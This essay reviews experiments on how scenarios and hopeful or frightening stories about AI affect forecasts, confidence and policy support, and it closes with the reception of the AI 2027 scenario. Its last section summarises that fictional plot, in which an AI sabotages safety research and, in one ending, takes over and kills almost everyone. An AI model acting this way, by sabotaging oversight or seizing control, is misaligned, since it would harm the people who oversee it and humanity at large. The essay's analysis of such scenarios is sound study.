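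The experts' average confidence could have stayed steady even if they became surer where they were right and less sure where they were wrong, or the reverse. So the average doesn't show that they were as overconfident at the end as at the start. It also doesn't show that they were overconfident at all, because it will take decades to find out which investments were wise.

### What one scenario did to the experts

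The answers experts gave before lunch show the effect of a single scenario. At the port, 71 percent of judgements had already changed by then. When a group considered an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of its experts' changed judgements about that investment became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. When the group considered an investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. An expert's advice about the next 30 years therefore depended partly on which scenario she received.

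The measure is slightly circular, since each expert's own vote helped decide which investments counted as useful. Persuasive colleagues may also have caused some of the scenario's apparent effect. Still, random changes of mind would not have followed the scenarios in this way, so this result is more convincing than the raw number of changes.

Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it only 37 percent of the time. Part of the reason is that someone who is already certain can't become more so. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that confident people discount a scenario that contradicts their own picture of the future. Scenarios are supposed to reduce overconfidence, but they had the least effect on the most confident judgements. A laboratory executive who is certain that AGI is two years away, or fifty, would probably be the participant least likely to revise that estimate.

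### More flexible plans

The third workshop, at the federal agency, tested what kind of plan people prefer. Twenty-seven experts considered 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports, border crossings and highway corridors. For each type they chose among four strategies, which ranged from carrying out specific projects to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure. Specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65 percent of their recommendations before the workshop to 50 percent after they had seen all the scenarios. The second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent, and the most flexible rose from 7 to 11 percent, though chance could explain that last rise.

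This is the study's most useful finding for people who plan under deep uncertainty, but it needs some caution. The questionnaire pointed out how flexible each strategy was, and the workshop format encouraged people to look for investments that suit many futures, so some experts may have given the answer they thought was expected. Even so, half of the recommendations were for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American infrastructure was in such poor repair that experts wanted to start building regardless of what the future held.

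For a government worried about AI, the flexible choice might be a standing budget for testing new models instead of a contract for a single test. The freight experts are more like ministers' advisers and company boards than students are. But they were not accountable for their recommendations, they used the scenarios only once, and forecasts of container traffic are not frightening. Shell's managers worked with scenarios year after year, which may have a different effect.

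### A best case and a worst case

Many people hear about the future of AI through two extreme scenarios, one wonderful and one terrible. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested a similar pair in product demand forecasting. Sixty-eight business students at Bilkent University in Turkey forecast the next week's demand for six phones and tablets. All of them saw charts of demand over the past 20 weeks. One group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read a best case and a worst case for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and a helpful economy, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

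The researchers had made each chart by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. The students also said how likely demand was to fall within 5 percent of their forecast, and decided how to divide a factory's capacity among the six products. The researchers used the stated likelihoods to calculate how much variation each student expected. For example, suppose a student forecasts 140 units and is 80 percent sure that demand will fall within 5 percent of that, between 133 and 147. That implies a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 5.5 units.

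| | Average error of forecast (units) | Spread that students expected, steady products | Spread that students expected, erratic products | Expected sales from their plans (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 665 |
| Mild pair | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 628 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 643 |
| Correct or best possible | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 696 |

The scenarios made the forecasts worse and had no measurable effect on overconfidence. A correct forecast of 125 would have been within 5 percent of the actual figure only about 38 percent of the time for the steady products and 20 percent for the erratic ones. Almost all the students were far surer than that of being within 5 percent, and they hardly noticed that some products were twice as erratic as others. The scenarios also led to worse production plans. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with a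 computer program's and corrected for unused capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The scenarios seem to have hurt the forecasts because of how students combined the stories with the charts. People who extend a chart by eye tend to give too much weight to the last point. One phone had averaged about 122 units a week but sold only 99 in the final week. In the researchers' statistical model, a final figure that low lowers a student's forecast by about 24 units without scenarios and about 34 with them. The drop fits the story about the supplier, so the student takes that story seriously and neglects the cheerful one. If sales had just risen, the cheerful story would have seemed like the explanation.

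This account is an inference, since nobody asked the students which scenario they had relied on. By design, the scenarios could not help, because demand varied randomly around 125 units. A student who took the supplier dispute seriously was wrong only because the researchers had invented it. In a real company, news of a dispute might improve the forecast. The experiment shows that presenting two opposite stories together is not enough to make people balance them. The students didn't notice any harm and rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, which is a reason to distrust the self-reported improvement in Meissner and Wulf's study.

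### Could a utopia and a dystopia do the same?

A minister who reads a utopian and a dystopian story about AI soon after a serious accident could take the accident as a sign that the dystopia has begun. If she reads them after a medical breakthrough, she might lean towards the utopia. Unlike the random figures in the experiment, these events are real evidence, and she should give them some weight. But a story that fits the latest news may lead her to give them too much.

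Reading a utopian and a dystopian AI story together could make the minister surer that change will be fast. In both stories, AI usually becomes extremely powerful soon, and the difference is whether that is good. An impressive new model fits both, and neither includes the possibility that progress keeps its present pace. The phone scenarios did not have this problem, because the best and worst cases differed in sales, which the students had to forecast. Goodwin and colleagues tested nothing like this effect, but it would be easy to test by asking readers when they expect powerful AI as well as whether they expect it to go well.

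People may also favour one scenario in a pair because it suits them. Goodwin and colleagues cite work by Newby-Clark and others in which people predicting how long their own tasks would take focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. An AI laboratory that asks its engineers for a best and worst case for finishing a safety test might therefore end up with a schedule close to the best case.

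Each extreme scenario can also distort how people judge the other. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a particular scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, even though, in principle, describing the best case doesn't change what would happen in the worst case. A board that reads about a golden age of AI could in this way come to expect more damage from an AI accident, without learning anything new about accidents. The same effect would widen the board's range of forecasts. That might improve the range, since most ranges are too narrow, but it would leave the board too sure of what each extreme would bring.

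### Scenarios as advice alongside a forecast

Decision-makers often receive a scenario together with a forecast from a statistical model. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. They then asked individuals and groups for their own forecasts. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios in this study increased people's confidence in the ranges they gave. They also cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol, in which people who read an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Adding a middle scenario may therefore not prevent overconfidence.

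Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023), in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, reviewed this research, ran a further experiment and concluded that scenarios have mixed benefits for forecasters. Scenarios can lead people to underestimate uncertainty, but they can also make people more willing to accept a model's forecast. This helps when the model is good, as it was for the phones, where the computer program's average error of 10.7 units was well below that of any group of students. It could do harm on questions about AI that have no reliable model.

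### Asking for surprises

Scenario workshops usually ask for outcomes that are extreme "yet still plausible", in the belief that "plausible" leads people to consider more extreme ones than "probable" would. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 264 university graduates recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of the forces that affect British house prices and English deaths from Covid-19, then gave a high and a low value for prices and for deaths about six months to a year ahead. Depending on their group, they were asked for values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

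For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £75,000 in the "probable" group, £90,000 in the "plausible" group and £190,000 in the "surprising" group. For Covid-19 deaths, the "surprising" group again gave the widest ranges, and the other two groups did not differ significantly. More complicated diagrams had no effect on the width of the ranges.

A facilitator can easily change one word, and the result suggests that "plausible" futures stay close to what people already expect. But the participants who gave surprising values did so because the researchers had asked them to, and a wider range is not necessarily better calibrated. A 90 percent range for the arrival of AGI that runs from next month to 2300 will probably contain the right date, but it won't help a board set a budget. The participants also worked alone, for about 20 minutes, on subjects in which few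 would have been experts.

Another recent experiment, not involving scenarios, may help explain why confidence is so hard to reduce. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, found that people distort information while making a decision, and that this distortion makes them overconfident. If the same happens in a scenario exercise, a board that already leans towards one policy will read each new scenario as support for it.

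### How agencies settle on one scenario

Government agencies often plan around one scenario even when they have several. Montgomery and Nelson call this *anchoring*, in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones. They write that American agencies from the Secret Service to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, frequently commission futurists to explore specific scenarios, and that predictions then drift towards those scenarios. Anchoring is more likely when an agency has only one scenario, but they consider it common even when it has asked for several.

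Montgomery and Nelson take their historical example from RAND. The psychologist Nancy Kanwisher found that 90 percent of its nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson argue that these scenarios encouraged the military to keep its weapons on hair-trigger alert and to design its chain of command for speed, both of which made accidental war more likely. A ministry with ten scenarios about AI could have the same problem if nine of them share one starting assumption, such as a race against China.

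Even a favourite success story of scenario planning attributes the decision to a single scenario. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios, and the one about a deregulated, global market convinced them to buy a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001. The purchase may have been sensible in the other three futures too.

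Montgomery and Nelson cite psychological research and historical examples, but they didn't measure any official's beliefs before and after a briefing. So it is unclear how often agencies anchor on a scenario, or whether the scenario shapes their plans or officials choose one that suits a plan they already have. The advice to commission a varied set, with commonplace futures among the exotic ones, is sensible either way. They also warn that a larger set can make it harder to judge which scenario is most likely, and an official who can't tell may return to the first one she read.

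### Choosing a format for a briefing

If an adviser gives a minister only one scenario, it is likely to shift her towards policies that would work in that future, and will probably make her feel better informed than she is. That could be acceptable if she had overlooked that future altogether. But the choice of scenario is then a large part of the advice, and the adviser should be able to defend it.

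A pair of extreme scenarios is more useful for testing a plan than for making a forecast. The minister can ask whether a proposed safety rule would work in both futures without deciding how likely either one is. If she also needs a forecast, her staff should collect it before anyone reads the pair, because the evidence that opposite stories balance each other out is weak. That evidence comes from students and small commercial questions, so it is unknown how much reading the pair would harm a ministry's forecast.

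A fuller set of scenarios takes more time. The freight workshops suggest that spending a day on one can change experts' recommendations and make them more willing to keep their options open, but it didn't make them less confident on average. To improve its staff's calibration, an organisation would do better to have them make forecasts, score the results and take the kind of short training that helped forecasters in the American intelligence tournaments.

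## What do hopeful and frightening stories about AI change in their audiences?

Most people hear about the future of AI from headlines, speeches, films and public talks rather than in workshops. In experiments over the past few years, this kind of material has usually changed how worried people are, but has had a weaker and less reliable effect on the policies they support. Only a few studies have examined what people do afterwards. Nearly all the participants were members of the public, and most answered questions within minutes of reading.

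### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

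The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. That jump is large partly because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range (40–60%) to the midpoint of the next (60–80%). The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

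People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17 to 28 percent. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed the most. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and their confidence rose by 0.80 points. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend.

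People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares see as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive talk would produce the same pattern whether or not its arguments were sound. Someone who has just discovered a question on which specialists disagree could reasonably become less confident. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and their median answer was 5 percent.

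The survey had no control group, such as an audience at a lecture on another subject, and the speaker co-wrote it. The audience was also sympathetic from the start, since 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have given a higher number out of politeness. The result is still relevant to officials, because a minister who spends an hour with one persuasive expert is in much the same position as the newcomers at Harvard.

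### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harm?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

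The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no drop when the question was repeated with 4,800 people in the third experiment. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of what they had read.

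With samples this large, the finding is good evidence that worrying about one risk does not make people worry less about the other. But a respondent can rate both risks highly, while a minister with a single safety budget has to choose between them, so voters could stay just as worried about biased algorithms while officials spend their time on extinction. Headlines are also very short, and a reader who spends an hour on a detailed story about a catastrophe might react differently.

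Longer texts also seem to raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. Concern rose after every story. But everyone read a story, so part of the rise could have come from answering the same questions before and after reading.

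### Does an earlier date make people worry more?

A scenario such as AI 2027 puts enormous change only a few years away, which might worry readers more than a date of 2060 would. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no timeline.

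The earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, according to the abstract in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a notice from Menon's university, UC Merced. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

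Taken separately, only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the distant date more credible. That may be right, but the result doesn't show that the 2060 version worried people more than the 2026 version did. One group's result can be statistically significant while another's just misses the threshold, even if the two groups hardly differ.

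The experiment tested a date with very little story attached. AI 2027 also gives reasons for each step toward its date, and reasons were what shifted predictions in Levi and Pryor's experiment. People may also find a near date easier to believe now than they did in early 2024. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that urgency alone changes minds, but it is weaker evidence about a long scenario that argues for its timetable.

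### Why dystopias come more easily than utopias

People asked to imagine a future with AI find a bad one easier to describe than a good one. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none in science or technology programmes. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future, however unlikely, and, separately, to say what they expected to happen.

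Students described negative futures quickly, often with a plot taken from a film in which robots revolt or machines rule. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including people who never watch it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," said one. Their descriptions of positive futures were shorter and vaguer, with better health care, or robots that cook and clean, in a society that otherwise resembled today's. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

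Yet most students did not expect the disasters they could picture so easily. They typically placed these disasters one or two hundred years away and thought the modest conveniences more achievable. This complicates the older finding that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. People can discount an image that obviously comes from a film, but they have less reason to discount a scenario with dates, charts and footnotes. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that people may also dismiss real dangers because they sound like film plots.

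Interviews with sixty students in one city can't establish how common the gap is. The interviewers also didn't show anyone a story, so they can't tell whether films caused it. Several students pointed out that a story needs conflict, which suggests that a good utopia may just be hard to write. The gap could still affect planning. If an adviser asks a board to sketch a best and a worst case for AI, she will probably get a detailed disaster and a few pleasant generalities. Support theory predicts that the board will then overestimate how likely the disaster is.

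### A politician's promise or warning

The largest experiment to compare optimistic and pessimistic stories was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A control group of about 3,300 people read no statement. The rest read three paragraphs from an invented politician:

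- The optimist predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimist predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether people would sign one of three real Change.org petitions that matched the three statements.

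| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on demand for intervention, even though nearly two thirds of people already wanted intervention, which left less room for the figure to rise than to fall. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education. Some of this increase may have come simply from thinking about the subject.

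The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad, because the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign but the pessimistic one did not. Battiston and colleagues registered the study in September 2024 as *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024). Their *Analysis Plan for "Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI"* drew on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and predicted that the pessimistic statement would mobilise more people than the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement did not increase willingness to sign, so the results lean in that direction only because the optimistic one reduced it.

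Each statement had the most influence on people who had disagreed with it beforehand, the opposite of the plan's main prediction about prior beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the warnings about lost jobs mainly affected people who had been optimistic. The stories therefore brought opinions somewhat closer together. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that utopian and dystopian stories will polarize the public, but the statements came from an invented politician with no party, who is an unusually neutral messenger.

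About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so other news had drawn people's attention. The smaller sample could also have missed a difference of a few points. Still, nothing suggests that one short statement has a lasting effect.

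Each statement combined a prediction with a promise, which makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who reads that a politician will both promote AI and protect workers may think that the problem is being handled and a petition is unnecessary. If so, the promise kept her from signing, not the uncertain future. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and few voters read a speech that closely.

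### Two kinds of hope

A hopeful text can also increase support for regulation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read a fearful, a hopeful or a mixed article. All three articles explained that AI might cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fearful article dealt only with these risks, the hopeful one also described promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

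The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of all three articles supported regulation by a federal agency more than the control group did. The three groups didn't differ significantly, though average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Johanna attributes this partly to how credible people found the article and how well they thought regulation would work.

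This seems to contradict the result from Battiston and colleagues, whose optimistic statement made people less keen on intervention, but the two texts offered hope about different things. The politician in the optimistic statement said AI would be good for people, while in the hopeful article AI was dangerous and something could be done about it. A story about a utopia in which AI cures diseases and nothing goes wrong resembles the politician's statement and could weaken support for precautions. A "theory of victory" is more like the hopeful article.

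That explanation is a guess based on two quite different experiments, one about jobs and one about extinction. Johanna used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could have caused the difference. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Testing the explanation would require giving one group a description of a utopia without danger and a comparable group an account of danger being overcome.

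In another American experiment, in May 2024, a nationally representative sample of 3,165 people read either a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a similar article on its risks, or only a short definition. The articles influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for its development. Each article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so it is hard to know which promise or warning mattered.

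### When a risk feels close but opinions stay put

*Psychological closeness* is how near and personally relevant a possible event feels. People who communicate about risk often try to increase it, hoping that people who can picture a disaster in their own lives will support measures against it. Two studies on subjects other than AI show that greater closeness often does not lead to that support.

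*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own future. A participant answers questions about her life, and language models use the answers to draft an opening. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while the system offers short suggestions that she can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those who wrote stories this way imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, the imagined event was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day.

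The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
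| Closeness, satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support, satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the issue than about 64 percent of the people who read the expert's story. Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for policy rose clearly only for satellites.

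Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's opinions on science funding were already more settled. The subject had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. The system also had more effect on people who knew little about science funding. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also replaced the two policy questions with seven between the experiments, which may account for some of the difference in results.

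Concrete detail helped some writers and put others off. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. One participant in the second experiment found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. Similarly, an official who imagines an AI failure ruining her week could become more anxious without learning which law would have prevented it.

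Both of these futures were bad, and the study leaves positive ones to later work. It is therefore unknown whether a utopia can be made to feel as close. The Budapest interviews suggest that people would need more help with it.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to use family ties to make climate change feel closer. The 1,654 American parents in the study all read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. Some parents read a formal report, some read letters an AI had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and some read letters it had written in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age, gender and location.

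Parents who read the letters felt more empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. But their support for a package of climate policies was almost the same as that of parents who read the report. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letters and 0.05 lower after the child's. Each parent could also give a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The share who did so was three or four percentage points higher among letter readers, but this difference could be due to chance.

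The letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's version and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits the experiments on best-case and worst-case pairs, where the effects of opposite stories didn't cancel each other out. An AI laboratory that publishes a hopeful scenario alongside a frightening one might leave readers doubting that the hopeful one can be reached.

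Powdthavee and colleagues dropped nearly a third of the participants who had passed their quality checks, because those participants hadn't opened both futures. This left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups started out about equal, more people gave up on the letters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. That would exaggerate the effect on empathy. It would also make the lack of an effect on support for policy more convincing, since interested parents would probably have been more supportive anyway.

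The parents also read finished letters, while users of the As-If Machine wrote much of the story themselves. Writing a story may change opinions more than reading one. But opinions on climate policy were probably also more settled than opinions on satellites, and no experiment has separated the two explanations. It is hard to tell how settled public opinion on AI is compared with these cases. AI is constantly in the news, like science funding, but many people have probably never considered whether, say, a laboratory should need a licence to train a large model.

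### What people do after hearing a story

Many more people say they will act than actually do. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. The researchers couldn't link the signatures to the statements people had read, so the fall of about three points is only in stated willingness to sign. Some of those who changed their answer would never have signed anyway.

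*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about the risk of extinction will not build the public movement that AI safety needs. The experiments here neither confirm nor refute this. Battiston and colleagues asked about jobs rather than extinction. Johanna found that both the fearful and the hopeful article made people somewhat more inclined to read about AI risk and start conversations about it, but did not check whether they did. A movement also depends on people persuading and organising one another over months, which an online survey can't reproduce.

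One study did find a troubling change in conduct, an increase in lying. *Anticipating AI Revolution* describes two experiments in the Congolese cities of Goma and Bukavu, with 105 and 180 participants. Some participants first learned about the revolutionary capabilities of AI, and then everyone reported the results of coin flips and could earn money by lying. Honest reports should split about evenly, so researchers can detect dishonesty in a group without knowing who lied. In both cities, the people who had heard about AI reported significantly more of the outcomes that paid.

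The researchers theorized that people who expect a revolution become unsure whether today's moral rules will last, and so look after themselves. The AI group was readier to excuse bad conduct, but this did not explain the extra dishonesty, and the role of uncertainty is still an assumption. Both samples were small and came from a region with decades of armed conflict, where people may have particular reasons to doubt that rules will hold. Nobody has yet shown that the effect exists elsewhere, but if it does, it would matter a great deal inside AI companies, whose staff hear about a coming revolution every day.

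An informal test on 42 members of an online chat group is closer to the decisions leaders might face. About half of them imagined being president of the United States when a Chinese AI system begins to improve itself rapidly. China plans to give the system control of its military within weeks, and all the president's advisers recommend an immediate strike. About eight of these participants (38%) authorised the strike.

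The other half weren't asked that question, so the test can't show that the story made anyone more willing to attack. The scenario also ruled out the main alternative to striking, which was to wait and find out more, by stating that no further reliable intelligence would arrive in time. Everyone then estimated the chances of cooperation between the two countries over the next hundred years, and those who had read about the crisis were slightly more hopeful. For example, they gave a joint pause in AI development a 19 percent chance, compared with 13 percent in the other group. With about 20 people in each group, these differences are only suggestive.

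### Uncertainty and the people in charge

None of these studies was designed to test ministers, legislators or heads of AI laboratories. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do, and it examines several rival camps, including people who warn of an AI apocalypse. Its evidence is an analysis of the narratives themselves, which can show that a government's language matches a particular story, but not whether officials believed the story before making a decision or used it afterwards to defend one.

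The studies also provide little evidence on whether stories make people less able to tolerate uncertainty. Confidence rose at Harvard, but a person can be confident that the risk is about 50 percent and still be content to wait for more evidence. Powdthavee and colleagues asked parents how strongly they agreed that they were uncertain about the effects of climate change in 2050, and the letters did not significantly change their answers. That question measures how uncertain people feel, not how much the uncertainty bothers them.

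Battiston and colleagues found that people's willingness to take risks did not significantly alter the effect of the statements. But that isn't quite the right trait to measure, because some people happily bet on known odds but hate not knowing the odds. Psychologists have questionnaires for the *need for closure*, the desire for a definite answer of any kind, and a researcher could easily add one to an experiment like these.

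In the balanced statement, a politician openly called the future uncertain, and readers wanted government intervention more than the control group did, by 4 points. Admitting uncertainty evidently did not persuade them that the government should leave AI alone. This is limited evidence about the effect of admitting uncertainty, because the statement also mentioned possible job losses and promised new policies, either of which could have produced the increase.

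Familiarity with the issue may be the best guide to how people in power would react to these stories. At Harvard the newcomers changed most, and the As-If Machine generally had larger effects on people who knew less about the issue. But knowledge of AI made no significant difference in the survey by Battiston and colleagues. If the pattern holds for leaders, one more story will have little effect on a laboratory executive who has argued about AI risk for ten years, but it may have more on a minister who took over the technology portfolio last month. She may have to make a decision the same week she reads her first scenario.

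## What happened when AI 2027 reached policymakers?

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and within seven weeks the US vice president had discussed it in an interview. Few AI scenarios reach such a senior official. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

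To write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) extended trends in computing power and test scores, collected comments from more than 100 people, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of governments and companies. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021, and had correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports.

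The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2026 its AI speeds up its work on algorithms by 50 percent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because other steps in the research limit the pace. Later that year staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

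In the "race" ending, development continues, the AI gradually takes over running the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and this works.

### How likely the authors thought it was

Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their best guess and also one of many possible futures. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, such as whether the AI's goals would match its makers' intentions. They then had to fill in details they thought were individually unlikely. For instance, they gave the AI one specific set of goals, which Lifland remembers rating as perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. By the conjunction rule, the complete story must be less likely than that.

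Always choosing the most likely detail would also have produced a strange story. Lifland gives the example of a world with a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will include nothing extraordinary, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

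The title *AI 2027* leaves out its authors' caveats about timing. They did not all expect superhuman AI in 2027. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians were later. They kept 2027 because it was still the most likely single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that progress would be at least that fast. The authors also warned in the scenario that their account of 2027 was much less certain than their account of 2025 and 2026, and that the last stretch of progress could go five times faster or slower.

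### A vice president reads it

Newspapers covered the scenario from the first week. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario". Lifland says the attention was at around the 90th percentile of what the team had thought possible.

On 21 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Vice President JD Vance. Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) lists the social effects of AI, immigration and trade as topics of the interview. Vance said he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers took this as proof that the scenario had failed to persuade him, while others were encouraged that a vice president had not dismissed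 a pause outright.

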